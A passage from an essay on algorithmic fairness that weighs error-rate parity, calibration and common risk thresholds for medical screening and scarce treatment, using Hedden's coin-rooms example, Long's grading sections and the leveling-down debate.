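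Equal ratios are a weaker requirement than equalized odds. A test with error rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in the other has equal ratios, although both error rates are twice as high for the second group. Hellman also concedes that unequal ratios do not prove unfairness. Error rates depend on the mix of people being judged as well as on the standard of proof. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, courts should release far more of them than if the police had arrested only strong suspects, even under the same standard.

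On this view, unequal ratios give a reason to check the data and to ask whether the model compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman gives the example of a parole board that keeps victims of child abuse in prison longer because they are more likely to reoffend. The prediction may be accurate, but using it this way harms people further because of a wrong done to them.

This concern applies differently to screening and to rationing. If pollution has raised a group's cancer rate, an accurate screening model sends more of its members for scans, which helps them. But if a hospital gives scarce places to the patients most likely to survive, a group with a history of poor care will get fewer of them because its predicted survival is lower. Equalized odds would not prevent this, because it lets selection rates follow base rates. Comparing error rates is therefore an unreliable way to find compounded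 injustice, though finding it is one of Hellman's main reasons for comparing them.

Hellman also argues that benefits to other members of a group cannot make up for unequal errors. Suppose an exam wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades, which helps unprepared men who never took the exam compete for jobs. That benefit does not make the exam fairer to the men who took it. Similarly, freeing nurses to care for other Black patients does not make an alert fair to the ill Black patients it misses.

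### Hedden's rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tries to show that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves by describing a plainly fair predictor that has unequal error rates. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

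Suppose room A has 12 people with a 75% chance and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, the results are as follows:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Heads predicted | 12 | 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
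| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor violates equalized odds by a wide margin, although the base rate is 50% in both rooms. But it ignores which room a person is in, uses the only relevant fact about each person, and cannot be improved. Anyone who moved to the other room with the same coin would get the same prediction. Hedden believes the predictor is perfectly fair and concludes that equalized odds is not a necessary condition of fairness. If the predictor is perfectly fair, its unequal error rates do not make it even slightly unfair.

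One counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary, so it does not matter that the rooms are unrealistic. But Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences people's lives. The argument also concerns predictions more than decisions, and Hedden allows that a society might respond to injustice by using different risk thresholds for different groups.

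In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes only that coin, whereas most predictions about people come from data on other people who resemble them. This matters in medicine, where a model might give 300 patients a 30% risk when a further test could show that 100 of them have an 80% risk and the other 200 a 5% risk. If a hospital tests one group less thoroughly, more of that group's patients will have middling scores, like the people in room B, and the model will make more mistakes about them, mistakes that better care could have prevented. Hedden's example shows that a gap in error rates can be fair when the predictor already uses the best evidence anyone could have, which clinical models seldom do.

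Another possible reply, which does not defeat Hedden's argument, is that nobody is a "heads person" until the coin lands, so nobody has a claim to be treated as one. Hellman notes that it is unclear what counts as an error when a score predicts the future. A patient with a tumor already has it, so the argument from equal need seems stronger for cancer screening than for predicting a heart attack within ten years. But Hedden's example can be changed so that the coins have already landed and are hidden under cups. The predictor still misses 40% of the people with heads in room B and 10% in room A, and nobody would have done better in the other room.

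The rooms example also raises a problem for a more recent alternative. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that a procedure is fair if its predictive values are equal across groups, and that this is the only formal test. In the rooms, the predictive values are 75% and 60%. If Hedden's predictor is fair, equal predictive values are not necessary for fairness either, unless Hinsch's test is calibration of the whole score.

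Hinsch requires that, in addition to procedural fairness, the burdens on individuals be proportionate and the results fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society. A critic of unequal error rates could use these two further requirements, especially when treatment is scarce. Hinsch adds that the distinctive harm of discrimination arises when people face the same rejection nearly everywhere. If hundreds of hospitals use the same alert, the patients it misses at one hospital are likely to be missed at others.

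### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that a false positive rate does not measure the risk a person faces. In Long's main example, a teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

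The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2. Two of the Bs in section 1 and four of those in section 2 go by mistake to papers that deserved an A. Section 1 has 20 A papers and section 2 has 10, so 10% of the A papers in section 1 wrongly get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, whose A paper in section 2 got a B, complains that he would have been safer in section 1. Long replies that he would not, because a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, and that Filbert can therefore complain about the mistake but not about which section he was in.

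If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, three of them by mistake, its false positive rate would be 15%, still well below section 2's 40%. Yet Filbert would now have a reason to prefer section 2. Long argues from such cases that a higher false positive rate gives people no reason to wish they belonged to another group. Without such a reason, Long concludes, they have no grounds to complain that the procedure is unfair, and if nobody has such grounds, the inequality does not by itself make the procedure unfair.

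The first step holds if the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in either section. It can fail if the teacher uses the section as evidence. In the earlier blood-test example, the most accurate score adds a point for patients in group A and subtracts one in group B. An ill patient with a test result of 0.5 would have an estimated risk of 95% in group A and 27% in group B. At a threshold of 50%, the hospital would flag this patient only in group A. The patient therefore has an obvious reason to prefer group A, even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

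The score may still be fair despite that preference, since the evidence about the two groups differs. The preference blocks Long's argument only for models that use group membership or something close to it. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) find conditions under which equal error rates amount to envy-freeness, meaning that nobody would rather be treated as somebody else is. That suggests Long's first step holds in some settings but not in others.

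Long's second argument concerns what equalizing false positive rates would require. Suppose a program gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in the COMPAS data have a higher false positive rate, so equalizing the rates would mean raising their threshold and giving the money to fewer of them. The same problem arises in cancer screening, where being flagged also leads to help. If one group has more cancer, more of its healthy members will probably have needless scans. Raising that group's threshold would reduce those scans but leave more tumors undetected.

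Long says similar arguments apply to false negative rates, but they are weaker in screening. A hospital can equalize the share of tumors it finds by scanning more people in the group with less cancer. If scans are cheap and safe, the extra scans do little harm and find some tumors.

### What a lottery shows

Long also explains why equal error rates seem fair. Suppose 50 men and 100 women qualify for a trip, everyone knows who they are, and there are 120 places. A fair lottery gives each qualified person the same 20% chance of being left out. The expected share of qualified people left out is then the same for men and women, which is what equal error rates require. Long thinks people carry this intuition over to cases where nobody knows who qualifies. In those cases, the decision maker can only treat people fairly in light of the evidence.

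The same contrast arises with a scarce treatment. If biopsies have confirmed a disease in 100 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and there are 150 places, a lottery among them treats half of those in each group. But in the earlier example with 400 places, the hospital knew only that 200 patients in group A and 600 in group B had a 30% risk. A fair draw gave each of those 800 patients a 50% chance, yet it reached 30% of the ill patients in group A and 45% in group B. The difference arose because 40 of the 100 ill patients in group A had a 5% risk score and were left out of the draw, compared with 20 of the 200 in group B.

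Whether those 40 patients have a complaint seems to depend on why they looked healthy. If no available test would have revealed their illness, they were unlucky. If they looked healthy because the hospital had ordered fewer tests for group A, they have a strong complaint, and the unequal true positive rates result from that neglect. As a remedy, they would most want the missing tests.

### One standard of risk

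Corbett-Davies and Goel think fair treatment means holding everyone to the same standard of risk. Under such a standard, the minimum risk of illness at which a hospital treats patients should be the same for every group. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of two talks, Goel recommends using the most accurate risk estimates available and treating people with similar risks similarly.

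Contrary to Hellman, Long gives a reason why calibration matters for action as well as belief. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and judges detain everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of wrongful detention, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The judges are in effect using a lower threshold for Black defendants, even if they do not know it. Similarly, doctors using a cancer score miscalibrated in this way would in effect apply different biopsy thresholds to different groups.

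Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not ordinarily regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. On this view, hospitals should be open in principle to correcting unequal false positive rates. The comparison with hiring is less persuasive when a score determines medical treatment, because a patient whose risk is overestimated may get a drug or a biopsy that does more harm than good.

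In practice, two patients with the same score may not have the same risk. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a common threshold can be a misleading notion of fairness because it ignores differences in risk that the model fails to capture. Goel likewise says that a common threshold is not suitable in every case.

The harm from an error can differ between groups too, and Long accepts that this can justify or even require different thresholds. Suppose a missed tumor is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy for patients without a regular doctor, but only five times as bad for patients with one, because the doctor will probably find the tumor soon. By the threshold formula given earlier, the hospital should offer a biopsy at a tumor risk of 10% to patients without a regular doctor and about 17% to patients with one.

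When treatment is scarce, patients at equal risk may not have equal claims to it. Two patients may be equally likely to die without a transplant, even though only one is likely to survive with it. A common standard has to specify whether treatment goes first to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most, and the argument for consistency does not determine which.

### Leveling down

In the first worked example of post-processing, the hospital equalized error rates by missing 10 more ill patients in group A and raising 90 more false alarms there. Nobody in group B received better care. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this leveling down. They trace it to the field's usual definition of fairness as shrinking the gaps between groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. Under that definition, worse performance for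 one group can count as progress even if no other group gains.

One objection to equalizing error rates is that it can harm one group without helping the other. For example, if a cancer screening model finds 80 of 100 tumors in one group and 70 of 100 in another, lowering the first figure to 70 would leave ten more people with undetected cancer and help no one in the second group.

An egalitarian can answer that equality is one value among several, so leveling down would improve matters in one respect and still be wrong overall. This answer keeps the principle, but it gives a hospital no reason to adopt the correction. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives is a better defense, although it fits a lender better than a hospital. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field do not currently collect or report the evidence needed to justify leveling down.

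The leveling-down objection is weaker when places are scarce, because a place taken from one group goes to another. In the example with 400 places, equal opportunity moved places from group B to group A without reducing the number of ill patients treated, so the change raises a question of distribution, not of waste. Full equalized odds, which equalizes both error rates, came close to leveling down even though every place was in use. Compared with the random draw, it treated about one more ill patient in group A and 28 fewer in group B.

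### Raising the worst-served group

A hospital could instead try to improve care for the group that the model serves worst, without changing care for the others. In *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, Binns (2017) asks whether fairness should mean an equal chance of a benefit or the least possible harm to the least advantaged. The second standard avoids leveling down because a loss for the better-off never counts as a gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a related approach, "leveling up", in which every group must reach a minimum level of performance. For example, a screening program might require the model to find at least 75% of tumors in each group, and allow it to find 90% in one of them.

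Developers can also build this aim into training. In the method that Pfohl and colleagues tested on statin decisions, each round of training gives more weight to groups with larger errors. Each group's weight is multiplied by e^(η × error), where η controls how fast the weights change, and then all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.6 and 0.4, their new weights at η = 1 are 55% and 45%. In their tests, the method did not consistently lead to better decisions than ordinary training.

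Hedden's rooms suggest one reason the method can fail. The predictor is less accurate in room B, so the method would keep adding weight there, but more training cannot make a 60% coin more predictable. A fair requirement would apply to the avoidable part of a group's disadvantage. A hospital can estimate that part by adding tests or data for the group, or by comparing the model with skilled clinicians, as in the chest X-ray study described earlier.

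Raising a group's true positive rate does not always benefit that group, either. By the net-benefit reasoning given earlier, a lower threshold can find more cancers but leave the group worse off if it leads to too many needless biopsies. More informative tests could raise the rate without adding needless biopsies.

When treatment is scarce, the hospital also has to decide how to judge which group is worse off. Under the random draw for 400 places, group A had the lower true positive rate, but 110 of the 1,000 patients in group B were ill and untreated, compared with 70 of the 1,000 in group A. The hospital would move places to group A if it judged by true positive rate, and to group B if it judged by the amount of untreated illness.
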